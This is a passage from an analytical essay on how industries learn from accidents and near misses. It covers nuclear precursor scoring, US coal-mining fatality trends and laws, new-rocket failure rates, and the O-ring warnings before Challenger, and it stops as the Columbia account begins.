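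Two events supply 70% of the sum for 1969–79. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled all of Unit 1's emergency cooling systems. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, an instrument power failure misled operators about how much water was in the steam generators, which boiled dry. The average for a short period therefore depends heavily on whether it includes such an event. The programme's first report, in 1982, covered 1969–79 and estimated one severe core-damage accident per 430 reactor-years. For 1980–81 the estimate was one per 6,250. Sattison reports that analysts credited the improvement to more reliable systems and added protection, but two years are too few to measure its size.

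The fall continued in the 1990s. Sattison's yearly counts add up to 199 precursors in 1988–97, 51 of them important. In 2015–24 there were 74, two of them important. Much of the decline came between 1992, which had 27 precursors, and 1994, which had nine. In those years analysts began to give plants credit for recently added backup equipment, and then switched to more detailed models of individual plants. Plants really had added the equipment, but some of the fall may come from the new models. Sattison thinks the methods changed so many times that nobody should use the reports to judge overall trends in risk.

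The NRC is more willing to do so, with two caveats. The simple calculations that analysts used before 1992 may have overstated some scores. But early screening usually excluded the failure of one piece of equipment if a backup still worked. Later analysis showed that such failures can exceed the threshold, so the early counts are probably too low.

The decline in significant precursors is too large to result from these changes alone. If analysts had overstated every score from 1969–79 by a factor of ten, 13 of the 41 events would still be significant, compared with one since 2000, and American plants ran for far fewer reactor-years in the earlier period. The precursor record therefore supports the evidence from core-damage accidents and scrams that safety improved greatly before the late 1990s, but it doesn't show whether the improvement continued.

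### Faults without an event

The programme can score only what somebody has found. In early 2002, staff at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant. Analysts combined this with other faults at the plant, including a sump that debris could have clogged, and reached a score of 6×10⁻³, or about one in 170. No event since 1985 has scored higher. The corrosion had been going on for years, but it added nothing to the programme's figures until staff found it.

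The models can handle corrosion of this kind once somebody has reported it, because they already include a sudden loss of coolant. Fukushima is a harder case because there would have been no failure to report. The programme covers only American plants, but at a similar plant on the day before the tsunami, the diesel generators would have worked and the sea wall would have matched its approved design, so the programme would have had nothing to score.

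Even if one diesel generator at such a plant had been broken for a month, the score would have understated the danger, because the model would have estimated the chance that the remaining generators failed from their own faults, when one wave could disable nearly all of them. The NRC did not include earthquakes in all its plant models until December 2017, or high winds until 2020. Most of the models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts judge those risks from other studies. The NRC also scores each reactor separately, whereas the tsunami led to three meltdowns at one site.

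The South Texas plant is an American example of a shared weakness that stayed hidden. In 2014 CenterPoint Energy, which runs the switchyard, moved the shunt reactor closer to the towers that carried both of Unit 1's outside power circuits. The plant's safety screening considered the new circuit breakers that CenterPoint was installing at the same time, but not the move. A single fire could then have cut off both circuits, but the programme had no event to score until a fire did so ten years later.

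A near miss can also be important without a high score. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977, which foreshadowed Three Mile Island, scored 10⁻³. That is the same as the lowest of the 41 significant precursors of 1969–79, 34 of which scored higher. The programme did not exist in 1977, but an official working down a list sorted by score would have reached the valve fault late. This supports Sattison's complaint that the programme ranked events by severity alone. The fault was worth correcting partly because it could easily happen again at other plants.

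### What defenders say

The NRC does not present the scores as a measure of total risk and says they should be only one input to any judgement about safety trends. It responds to the problem of incomplete models mainly by arguing that scoring real events helps to complete them. Analysts have used events to improve how the models treat operators' recovery actions and faults that disable several systems at once.

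Between 1990 and 1992 analysts scored 84 precursors and set aside 149 other events as potentially significant but impractical to analyse. In 1997 they set aside none. Sattison argues that if an event doesn't fit the models, the models may be inadequate. Looking for such events is a good way to find gaps that have already caused trouble, but a sea wall that is too low may cause no trouble until it fails.

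Another advantage of the programme is that it can score events even when nobody is at fault. In September 2023 a diesel generator at Sequoyah, in Tennessee, failed during a scheduled 24-hour test. The NRC found only a minor violation, which it could not directly link to the failure, so its inspectors had no finding to score. Hunter (2025), in *Failure of Emergency Diesel Generator '1B' During Testing*, nevertheless put the added risk at 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5×10⁻⁶ for the other. In the decade to 2024, 49% of precursors came from the programme's own analyses, up from a ten-year share of 31% in 2016, and the rest came from inspection findings.

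### Effects on the plants

It is much harder to show that the programme has made plants safer. The NRC sends each precursor analysis to the plant concerned to help it learn from operating experience. It attributes the long decline to its own initiatives and those of the plants, but does not isolate the programme's contribution. Sattison says an ideal programme would track how changes in plant design relate to changes in precursors, which would help to measure the programme's effect.

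At South Texas, the operator took the damaged shunt reactor out of service and plans to install a different design in a new location. It has also tightened its control over the switchyard company's changes. These measures followed from the fire and the plant's own investigation of its causes, and the operator would have had to repair the switchyard whatever the score.

The score did affect how the NRC treated the operator, which should have asked for permission before the 2014 move. Under the agency's enforcement policy, an unapproved change like this is a Severity Level III violation if its consequences score at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). The inspectors' score of 2.5×10⁻⁶ was above that threshold, and their analyst cited the precursor programme's figure to support it. With the plant's own diesel data, the score would have been just below the threshold. The NRC did not propose a fine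 because the operator had identified the cause and acted promptly to correct it.

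## US coal mining: deaths per miner and per hour since 1900

The table below uses yearly counts of US coal miners and coal mining deaths from *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, by the federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The table's last column adds up the miners employed in each year since 1900, giving cumulative exposure in miner-years.

| Year | Miners | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners | Cumulative miner-years |
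|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 680,492 | 3,242 | 4.8 | 4.6 million |
| 1909 | 666,552 | 2,642 | 4.0 | 5.9 million |
| 1929 | 654,494 | 2,187 | 3.3 | 21.1 million |
| 1930 | 644,006 | 2,063 | 3.2 | 21.7 million |
| 1950 | 483,239 | 643 | 1.3 | 32.1 million |
| 1968 | 134,467 | 311 | 2.3 | 36.2 million |
| 1970 | 144,480 | 260 | 1.8 | 36.5 million |
| 1980 | 253,007 | 133 | 0.53 | 38.6 million |
| 2000 | 108,098 | 38 | 0.35 | 41.9 million |
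| 2025 | 62,246 | 8 | 0.13 | 44.4 million |

Annual deaths fell by a factor of about 400 between 1907 and 2025, because the risk to each miner fell 37-fold and the number of miners fell 11-fold. The 1907 rate was unusually high. Five explosions killed 703 miners that December, according to Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker's *Underground Coal Mine Disasters 1900–2010*, and without them the year's rate would have been 3.7. The 2025 rate is based on only eight deaths, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.06 to 0.25.

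The regulator has included office workers in the count since 1973, which slightly lowers the rate because they face little danger. Even if a tenth of the people counted in 1980 worked in offices, leaving them out would raise that year's rate only from 0.53 to 0.58.

Deaths per miner can fall in a slump even if no hour of work becomes safer, because miners work fewer shifts. The National Mining Association, the industry's trade body, gives deaths per 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Its figures include contractors and office workers. The coal rate fell from 0.059 in 1980 to 0.039 in 2000 and 0.014 in 2023, the latest calendar year it covers. The total fall of 76% is almost the same as the 75% fall in deaths per miner, so changes in working time make little difference to the trend after 1980. They could make more difference in earlier decades.

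The improvement seems to have stopped around 2010. Deaths per 1,000 miners averaged 0.14 in 2011–15 and 0.15 in 2021–25. MSHA reports an hourly rate of 0.0085 for fiscal year 2025, half the previous year's, but the number of deaths fell from 11 to five, which could easily be chance.

### Testing the experience curve

Any two years in the record give an estimate of b, the exponent of the experience curve. For 1970 and 1980,

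b = ln(1.80 / 0.526) / ln(38.59 / 36.50) ≈ 22

The next table repeats the calculation for other periods. If coal mining had followed an experience curve, the values of b would be similar.

| Period | Cumulative miner-years grew by | Death rate fell by | b | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–29 | 256% | 16% | 0.13 | 0.9% |
| 1929–70 | 73% | 46% | 1.1 | 1.5% |
| 1970–80 | 6% | 71% | 22 | 11.6% |
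| 1980–2025 | 15% | 76% | 10 | 3.1% |

The values differ enormously. With the 1909–29 value, the curve predicts that the death rate would fall by less than 1% in the 1970s, whereas the 1970s value would mean that every doubling of experience divides the rate by more than four million.

The result doesn't depend on the choice of years, as the average for 1976–80 was 69% lower than the average for 1966–70. Americans mined coal long before 1900, but adding those earlier miners to the total would make its proportional growth in the 1970s even smaller.

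The calendar formula did better than the experience curve for jet airliners, but it too fails for coal mining, because the death rate fell 13 times as fast per year in the 1970s as in 1909–29.

One likely reason experience did so little to make mining safer before 1930 is that it stayed with individual miners. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) describes miners working alone in their own "rooms" and being paid by the ton. Skilled miners could tell from the sounds of the roof when it was about to fall. But each miner decided how many wooden props to set, and setting them took time away from loading coal. A typical foreman supervised about 80 men and rarely spent more than five minutes with each during a shift. Duane's work on equipment under test assumed that engineers would change a design after it failed, but nobody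 in these mines had the equivalent job.

### What the federal laws did

Congress passed eight main laws on coal mine safety between 1910 and 2006, usually after disasters. The table compares the average death rate in the five years before each law with the average in the five years after. The account of the laws comes from Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker, and the counts of miners and deaths come from MSHA.

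| Law | Disasters before it | Main change | Deaths per 1,000 before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Explosions of 1907 and others | Created the Bureau of Mines to do research | 3.84 | 3.40 | −11% |
| 1941 | Three in 1940, 226 deaths | Let federal inspectors enter mines | 2.27 | 2.64 | +16% |
| 1947 | Centralia, 111 deaths | Safety code with no enforcement, for one year | 2.64 | 1.54 | −42% |
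| 1952 | Orient No. 2, 119 deaths | Annual inspections, limited enforcement | 1.73 | 1.56 | −10% |
| 1966 | Several | Covered small underground mines | 1.74 | 1.70 | −3% |
| 1969 | Farmington, 78 deaths | Four inspections a year underground, fines, criminal penalties | 1.75 | 0.88 | −50% |
| 1977 | Scotia, 26 deaths | Moved enforcement to the Labor Department, more training | 0.76 | 0.52 | −31% |
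| 2006 | Sago, Alma and Darby, 19 deaths | Emergency plans, extra breathing equipment | 0.27 | 0.22 | −18% |

President Nixon signed the 1969 Act on 30 December 1969, so its row uses 1970 as the year of the law and compares 1965–69 with 1971–75.

Before-and-after comparisons like these are weak evidence that a law worked. Congress tends to act after a disaster, so the years before a law are often worse than usual, and the death rate would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. The 1947 law couldn't be enforced and soon expired, yet the second-largest fall followed it. The years before it were mostly war years, when the rate was higher than in the late 1930s.

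The case for the 1969 Act is much stronger. The death rate still fell by 47% when Farmington's 78 deaths are left out of the comparison. The Act also followed a long period in which the rate barely changed, averaging 1.79 in 1946–50 and 1.76 in 1964–68. According to *The Road to Zero* (Mark, 2024), a coal miner's risk of death fell by 9% between 1948 and 1968, compared with 36% for American industry as a whole and 49% for steel, so coal was not simply following a national trend.

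The 1977 Act cannot explain most of that decade's improvement, because the rate had already fallen to 0.59 by 1977. More inspection cannot explain the decline since the 1980s either. MSHA's figures imply that inspectors spent 3.0 hours per coal miner in fiscal 1984 and 3.2 in fiscal 2025, while the hourly death rate fell by 82%. Inspections may have become more effective, or the threat of them may have been enough to reduce deaths.

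### Roof bolts before and after the 1969 Act

Roof falls caused about half of all deaths in underground coal mines during the twentieth century. The most promising technology for preventing them was the roof bolt, a steel rod that miners fix into a hole drilled in the roof to hold the layers of rock together. The Bureau of Mines began promoting bolts in the late 1940s.

In *The Introduction of Roof Bolting to U.S. Underground Coal Mines (1948-1960)*, Mark describes an early Bureau study of five West Virginia mines that produced over two million tons of coal under bolts with no deaths and four lost-time accidents. The same mines had two deaths and 71 lost-time accidents over a similar period with timber supports. By 1957 more than half of the country's underground bituminous coal came from under bolted roofs. Yet the death rate from roof falls rose and reached its post-war peak in 1960.

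This is partly because bolts protect only the people underneath them. Over half the deaths happened between the last row of supports and the coal face, where miners were extending the tunnel. Mine operators also used bolts to save money. In 1950 a Bureau engineer, Leon Kelly, described a mine that started with four five-foot bolts in each row. When these held, the operator switched to three four-foot bolts. About 6% of the newly bolted roof then collapsed, which the operator thought was acceptable.

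Coal mines had many near misses in which a roof collapsed without hitting anyone. Mark (2024) cites a 1969 estimate that about 500 large roof falls occurred for each fatal one. Operators knew about these falls and could have used more roof bolts, but they treated the falls as a cost of production. Kelly warned that a serious accident would eventually happen.

Mark then examined the government's reports on roof-fall deaths in 1968. Mines with more than 15 employees had 55 fatal falls, and 32 of them involved plain violations of rules the Bureau had published years before. In almost all of these, the victim had gone beyond the last support. Several victims were foremen, and one had been a miner for 40 years.

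The 1969 Act required every mine to follow a roof control plan approved by the Bureau, which had been recommending such plans since the 1920s. By 1975–76 a miner's chance of dying in a roof fall was a third of what it had been in 1968. At the larger mines, the risk of dying during a blatant violation fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, and the risk of dying in a fall while following the rules halved.

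New equipment explains only some of the improvement. The Bureau ordered mines to fit protective canopies over machine operators, but by the end of 1974 only half of the machines that needed canopies had them. Mines had meanwhile increased bolts per ton of coal by at least 40% in five years. Mark concludes that most of the improvement came from using existing methods more thoroughly.

He works for MSHA, which has an interest in showing that regulation saves lives, but his account doesn't give inspectors all the credit. In 1970 the two Bureau districts that government auditors examined carried out only about a quarter of the required inspections, and operators were already adding bolts. Public anger over Farmington and the prospect of penalties seem to have had an effect before regular enforcement did.

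Technology mattered more in later decades. Machines that hold up the roof while miners install bolts became mandatory nationwide in 1988. Between 2005 and 2013, mines quadrupled their use of cable bolts, which are flexible enough to reach deep into the roof from a low tunnel. Reported large roof falls dropped by 70%, although production barely changed. In this case the near-miss count fell along with the deaths, and in 2016 no bituminous coal miner died in a roof fall.

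Accident rates leave out one harm from roof bolts. Drilling into the roof to install them releases silica dust, which scars the lungs. In 1957 nearly half of the 424 mines that used bolts had no protection against the dust except respirators. MSHA's table of deaths does not include miners who died years later from lung disease.

### Explosions, surface mines, the workforce and unions

The Bureau's early research concentrated on explosions, which caused 10,390 of the 11,615 deaths in underground coal mining disasters (accidents with at least five deaths) between 1900 and 2008. Its main achievement was rock dusting, in which miners spread powdered rock over coal dust so that the coal dust can't feed an explosion. By 1925 eleven states gave mines that used rock dusting a discount on accident insurance, and mines that didn't use it had trouble getting insured. Mark suggests that these incentives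 may have persuaded more owners than the research or the laws did.

Coal mining disasters fell from 20 in 1909 to about one every four years in 1985–2005. But most miners killed at work died in accidents that killed only one or two people. Disasters caused 17% of coal mining deaths in 1900–09, so preventing all of them would have cut the death rate only from 3.6 to 3.0 per 1,000 miners.

Surface mines have no roof to fall and little risk of an explosion, so the industry's move above ground must have lowered the overall death rate. Underground, 267 of 73,000 miners died in 1968, or 3.7 per 1,000. Subtracting them from MSHA's totals leaves 44 deaths among about 61,000 other workers, or 0.7 per 1,000. If the whole industry had moved above ground and nothing else had changed, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.7. The actual rate in 1980 was 0.53, even though many miners still worked underground.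 The shift above ground was modest at first, because the underground workforce also grew by almost half between 1968 and 1975–76. At 1968 death rates, the change in the mix of workers over those years would have lowered the overall rate by less than 10%.

The closure of small mines had a similar effect. In 1968 mines with 15 or fewer employees accounted for 10% of underground hours and 31% of deaths from roof falls. By 1975–76 they accounted for less than 4% of the hours. If death rates in small and larger mines had stayed at their 1968 levels, this shift would have cut roof-fall deaths per hour by about 14%, much less than the fall of about two-thirds that Mark found.

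A more experienced workforce does not explain the improvement in the 1970s either. The number of miners rose by 75% during the decade, so many must have been new. One man who died in a roof fall in 1975–76 had been a miner for six days. Newcomers may have had the advantage of not having spent years working under unsupported roof. Mark suggests that an older generation may have had to retire before the habit faded, though a miner died beyond the last row of bolts as recently as 2021.

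There is less evidence about unions. The United Mine Workers' contract included the Bureau's safety code, but the Bureau found that few mines followed their roof support plans. In the 1950s the union cooperated with the largest companies to raise wages, which encouraged them to mechanise faster. It also helped sponsor a national campaign against roof falls in 1960, the year the death rate from them peaked. Unions may still have made individual mines safer, but showing this would require comparing similar mines with and without a union.

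### How long a death makes a mine safer

Peter Madsen, who later led the airline study of near misses, tested whether coal mines learn from deaths. His 2009 paper, *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, used records of US coal mining accidents from 1983 to 2006, covering 938 fatal incidents and 20,864 mines, according to his university, BYU.

After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years. The effect then faded, and the risk returned to normal about five years after the accident. A minor accident cut the chance of a fatal one by only 7%, and only for a year. Safety therefore improved much less after minor accidents, which are common and could have served as warnings, than after fatal ones.

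Madsen could not tell from his data why the effect faded, but he points to staff turnover of 37% a year. If the people leaving came evenly from the whole workforce, 40% of those present at the accident would still be there after two years and 10% after five. Memory of the accident is probably lost more slowly than this, because new recruits tend to leave soonest.

A typical mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, so an 85% reduction for the two years after a fatal accident prevents about 0.007 further ones, or one for every 150 that occur. Mines that have just had a death are probably more dangerous than average, which would make the true benefit larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain much of the decline in the industry's death rate.

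Learning from other mines could matter more. Madsen found that a fatal accident lowered the chance of another at any mine in the country by 2.5% to 3%. With about 39 fatal accidents a year, each one would prevent roughly one other for each year the effect lasts. But such a small effect across the whole industry is hard to separate from the effects of new rules and equipment. Madsen thinks regulation explains why the effect on other mines was stronger after three or four years.

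Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied underground mines between 2000 and 2014 and got a different result for single deaths. After a fatality, inspections at the mine rose by 31% in the first year, and less severe accidents fell by 14% in the second. Severe accidents and deaths did not change significantly. This makes Madsen's 85% less certain but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because deaths at a single mine are so rare that even a large fall can be statistically insignificant.

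They found a bigger response to disasters at neighbouring mines. In the second year after a disaster, less severe accidents were down 18% and deaths per hour worked were down 80% at other mines in the same state. These mines also produced 11% less coal per hour. MSHA had not inspected them more often, but the number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by over 40%, which suggests that companies paid for more supervision.

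The paper advises caution about the 80% figure, because death rates in these states were already unusually low in some quarters before the disaster. It found no lasting effect on accidents beyond two years, though the loss of productivity may have lasted longer.

Valuing each life saved at $6.5 million, they estimate that the lost output cost $4.84 per hour worked, 2.5 times the $1.93 that the extra safety was worth. If deaths really fell by 80%, the costs and benefits would be equal at a value of almost $18 million per life. If deaths fell by less, that break-even value would be higher. The calculation omits permanent disabilities, which would add to the benefits if they also became rarer. It covers the extra precautions that mines took after these disasters, when the industry was already much safer than in 1970, so it is little help in judging whether the 1969 Act was worth its cost.

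### Upper Big Branch

In 2009 American coal mines had 18 deaths, the fewest on record at the time. The following April an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Deaths for 2010 rose to 48, the most since 1992. The death rate per 200,000 hours worked rose from 0.015 to 0.038, then returned to 0.015 in 2011.

Without the explosion, the 2010 rate would have been 0.14 deaths per 1,000 miners, close to the previous year's 0.13. Ordinary accidents had not become more common, so the yearly death rate would have given no warning of the explosion. Counts of small nuclear accidents have the same weakness.

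Inspectors' hours per coal mine had also risen by 53% between fiscal 2007 and fiscal 2009. The Upper Big Branch explosion came four years after the Sago disaster killed 12 miners in the same state, by which time most of the effect that Madsen measured would have worn off. The law that Congress passed after Sago dealt mainly with helping miners escape or survive until rescuers arrived, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no measurable effect on severe accidents. In 2014 a grand jury indicted the former chief executive of Massey Energy, the mine's owner, on criminal charges related to the explosion.

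## Rockets and the Space Shuttle: few flights, changing designs and misread warnings

Rocket engineers have very few flights to learn from. There were 263 attempts to reach orbit worldwide in 2024 (Kulu, 2025, *Small Launchers*), about a third of the number of commercial take-offs and landings at Washington's DCA airport in a single day. Many of those rockets were also new designs, so experience with earlier rockets may be of little help.

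### Failure rates by flight number

Seradata, which keeps a launch database, lists the first five flights of rockets introduced between 2010 and March 2025 in *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025). The last column below is calculated from only the 12 rockets on that list with five flights.

| Flight | Launches | Failures | Failure rate | Failures among the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 18 | 45% | 4 |
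| Second | 26 | 7 | 27% | 1 |
| Third | 18 | 1 | 6% | 0 |
| Fourth | 13 | 2 | 15% | 2 |
| Fifth | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The failure rate could fall without any learning if companies stop flying unreliable rockets. Kulu describes two such cases. Relativity Space cancelled Terran 1 after a partial failure in 2023, and ABL turned to missiles after its only launch attempt failed. The last column avoids this problem by following the same rockets throughout. They failed on four of 12 first flights and three of 48 later ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. The true improvement may be larger, because a company whose first rocket fails is less likely to reach a fifth flight.

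Experience with earlier rockets also helps. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) looked at new rockets worldwide between 1980 and 2002. Developers who had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, and experienced ones in 5 of 18. The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006), which covers nearly the same period, puts the failure rate on second flights at 57% for novices and 38% for experienced companies. The average failure rate for all launches since 1980 was about 6%, and new rockets failed at more than twice that rate for at least their first eight flights.

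These rates depend on what counts as new. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) found only 15 failures in 151 first and second flights by experienced American developers. It also counted existing rockets as new if they had, for example, a different upper stage or booster arrangement, and such variants fail less often than wholly new designs.

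Cross and Vesely also estimate how the risk of a hypothetical new rocket falls if every flight succeeds. It starts at 13.4% and drops to 1.3% after ten flights. Their figures closely follow

failure probability = 1 / (7.5 + 6.8n)

where n is the number of successful flights so far. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's formula for reactors gives the same curve if the rocket starts with an imaginary record of 0.15 failures in 1.1 flights. The estimate would therefore fall tenfold even if nobody changed the rocket, because each success is evidence that the rocket was good to begin with. Flying can reveal reliability without adding any, and a table of failures by flight number can't fully separate the two.

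Small samples have also misled analysts about whether new rockets are becoming more reliable. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* noted that three of ten brand-new rockets since 2000 had failed on their first flight, compared with half of those since 1990, and took this as a sign of improvement. The company's later figure of 18 in 40 doesn't support that conclusion.

### Falcon 9

SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown far more often than any other rocket now in service. The table gives its record up to 29 November 2026, excluding the 14 flights of the larger Falcon Heavy.

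| Version | First flight | Launches | Failures in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2010 | 5 | 1 (partial) |
| 1.1 | 2013 | 15 | 1 |
| Full Thrust, Blocks 3 and 4 | 2015 | 36 | 0 |
| Block 5 | 2018 | 650 | 1 |

Two of the first 20 Falcon 9 flights failed, and one of the next 686. Another rocket exploded on the launch pad in 2016, during preparations for an engine test, and destroyed its satellite. Applying Mooz's formula for losses to the flight failures gives a learning rate of about 46%, or 43% counting the pad explosion. Both rates are close to the 45% for jet airliners, but with only three or four failures the agreement is probably luck.

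Block 5 has failed once in 650 launches, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about one in 140. Few rockets have flown often enough to demonstrate a rate even that low, and a jet airliner with the same record would not be put into passenger service.

A high flight rate brings rare faults to light sooner. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches Falcon 9 Starlink mission*). At that rate, a fault that occurs once in 200 flights would appear about every 15 months. The Space Shuttle averaged 4.5 flights a year, so the same fault would have appeared about every 44 years. Falcon 9's first stage also lands after most flights, so engineers can inspect it for damage that did not cause a failure.

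As with airlines, reliability also attracts customers. SpaceX was its own main customer in 2025, when nearly three-quarters of its launches carried satellites for its Starlink network, so it could keep flying without persuading anyone else to accept the risk.

### What a new design does to the record

SpaceX plans to retire Falcon 9 in the next few years and replace it with Starship, a much larger rocket, and Falcon 9's flight record will not carry over. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance for launch companies, treats an upgraded stage or a large gain in performance as a reason to give past flights less weight, or none. It cites the change from Falcon 9 version 1.0 to 1.1 as an example. Repairs after an accident normally leave the earlier record relevant.

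Starship began badly even though SpaceX had years of practice with Falcon. The first full-scale test, in 2023, ended when the rocket tumbled and its self-destruct system fired. Live Science's *SpaceX's Starship reaches orbit for the first time* reports that the seventh and eighth flights exploded, the ninth fell short of its target, and another Starship blew up on the ground before the tenth. The tenth and eleventh flights, in 2025, went well. Starship first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, in September 2026.

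SpaceX had caught three Starship boosters in the mechanical arms of its launch tower before it first tried to catch an upgraded version in November 2026. WSVN's *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion* reports that this booster fell into the Gulf of Mexico and exploded. SpaceX gave no cause, and the new design may not have been at fault. The upper stage flew on, and the next day SpaceX caught an upper stage for the first time.

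Starship's failures are not directly comparable with Falcon 9's because they happened on test flights, and SpaceX chose to find faults by flying. According to FAA guidance, developers who take this approach fail more often at first than those who try to remove weaknesses before launch.

Two other new American rockets carried satellites for paying customers while their makers were still finding faults. Blue Origin's New Glenn left a satellite in too low an orbit on its third flight, in April 2026, apparently because an upper-stage engine produced too little thrust (The Space Review). In May another New Glenn exploded on the pad. Blue Origin traced the explosion to an oxygen valve on the BE-4 engine (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion*, 2026).

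United Launch Alliance's Vulcan uses the same engine. Its side boosters had malfunctioned on two flights, so the company grounded the rocket and made changes, although it had not found the root cause. The next Vulcan, in November 2026, failed to deliver 40 Amazon satellites. Central Florida Public Media's *Starship gets a catch. Vulcan misses a delivery* (2026) reports that the trouble occurred about nine minutes after the boosters separated, so they probably did not cause it. The company had responded to its near misses, but a new rocket can have several serious faults at once, and two warnings about one fault reveal little about the others.

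Pooling data from many rocket designs can hide learning. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) covers 795 American orbital launches between 1980 and 2015, 52 of which failed to deliver the payload properly or damaged it. Errors in design and in processes such as manufacturing occurred at a roughly constant rate over the 36 years. Go and colleagues think this is because engineers kept updating the rockets, which made them dissimilar systems. But failures caused by weather stopped after 1996, probably because of better forecasts and stricter launch rules. Those rules apply to any rocket, so they carry over to new designs.

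The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the US government on launches, instead grouped over 800 American and European launches by rocket family and found that experience with a family was one of the strongest influences on its reliability. The two findings are compatible because a family can improve with each flight while the industry's average stays level, if new families keep entering service.

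### Learning from failure and from success

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn*, studied orbital launches around the world between 1957 and 2004, measuring how an organization's past successes and failures each affected its later chance of success. They found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. The size of the failure and the organization's earlier experience also affected how much it learned.

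Researchers often describe fading knowledge with a stock that shrinks each year:

Kₜ = λ·Kₜ₋₁ + new experience

Here K is the stock of knowledge and λ is the share that survives from one year to the next. Half of a lesson is lost after 6.6 years if λ is 0.9, and after one year if λ is 0.5. Madsen and Desai's result means that λ is higher for lessons from failures than for lessons from successes. This fits Madsen's finding that coal mines stayed safer for longer after a death than after a minor accident.

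*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the method that most studies of learning from failure use, and cites Madsen and Desai among the studies that found learning. In simulations of organizations that never learned, the standard analysis still found strong, statistically significant learning.

A simple case suggests how this can happen. Suppose many companies each launch two rockets, and every launch has a 50% chance of failing. To measure learning from failure, an analyst takes the companies whose first launch failed and compares their second launch with their first. Half succeed the second time and none can do worse than before, so on average they seem to have learned from failure. Comparing them with companies whose first launch succeeded would remove the illusion, because half of those companies also fail on their second launch.

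Using improved methods, the same researchers found no direct evidence of learning from failure in liver transplantation. This makes the size of Madsen and Desai's effect uncertain, and the same doubt applies to Madsen's airline study, which also compared each organization with itself. It doesn't show that launch organizations failed to learn, and engineers do redesign parts that break.

### O-rings before Challenger

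The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, or about one for every 68 flights. In both cases NASA had seen the fault on earlier flights that landed safely. Such flights can be counted as successes. Go and colleagues, for example, class a Shuttle mission that returned with damaged tiles as a successful flight with a "latent error" and leave it out of their database of failures.

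Each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, although the design allowed for no erosion. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, responded by working out how much of a ring could burn away before it stopped sealing.

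The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticised this reasoning in an appendix to its report (1986). On one flight the gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut to the depth of a full radius, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that nobody understood why the erosion varied, so nobody could say that it would stop at a third next time.

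The worst damage had come on the coldest launch, at 53°F (12°C). Much colder weather was forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, and the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

In that evening's discussion, managers had looked at temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, and these showed no clear pattern. The commission added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, as did all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

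(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. The near misses held useful information, but only in comparison with the uneventful flights.

The 24 Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident had also landed safely. At the Shuttle's eventual rate of one loss in 68 flights, 24 flights without a loss would happen 70% of the time. By the 3/n rule, the run was consistent with a risk as high as 12% per flight. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the risk at about one in 100,000 and its working engineers at about one in 100.

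### Normalised deviance

The Rogers Commission blamed the decision to launch largely on poor communication, because the senior officials who approved it did not know that Thiokol had at first advised against it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying NASA's documents, gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that most of the people who accepted the erosion did so knowingly and followed the rules.

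Vaughan calls this pattern the normalization of deviance. When engineers found damage beyond the limits they had expected, they formally treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. The next analysis started from the new limit, so each step looked small. In 1985, after gas burned through a primary ring on one flight, a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

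The two explanations call for different remedies. If the commission was right, better reporting of warnings to senior managers would have helped. On Vaughan's account, more reports of erosion would have made little difference, because the people receiving them had already decided that erosion was normal. Her explanation fits the years before the accident better, while the commission's fits the evening before the launch, when some of the engineers objected.

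### Foam before Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the Shuttle's left wing. During the return to Earth on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and the Shuttle broke up, again killing seven people.

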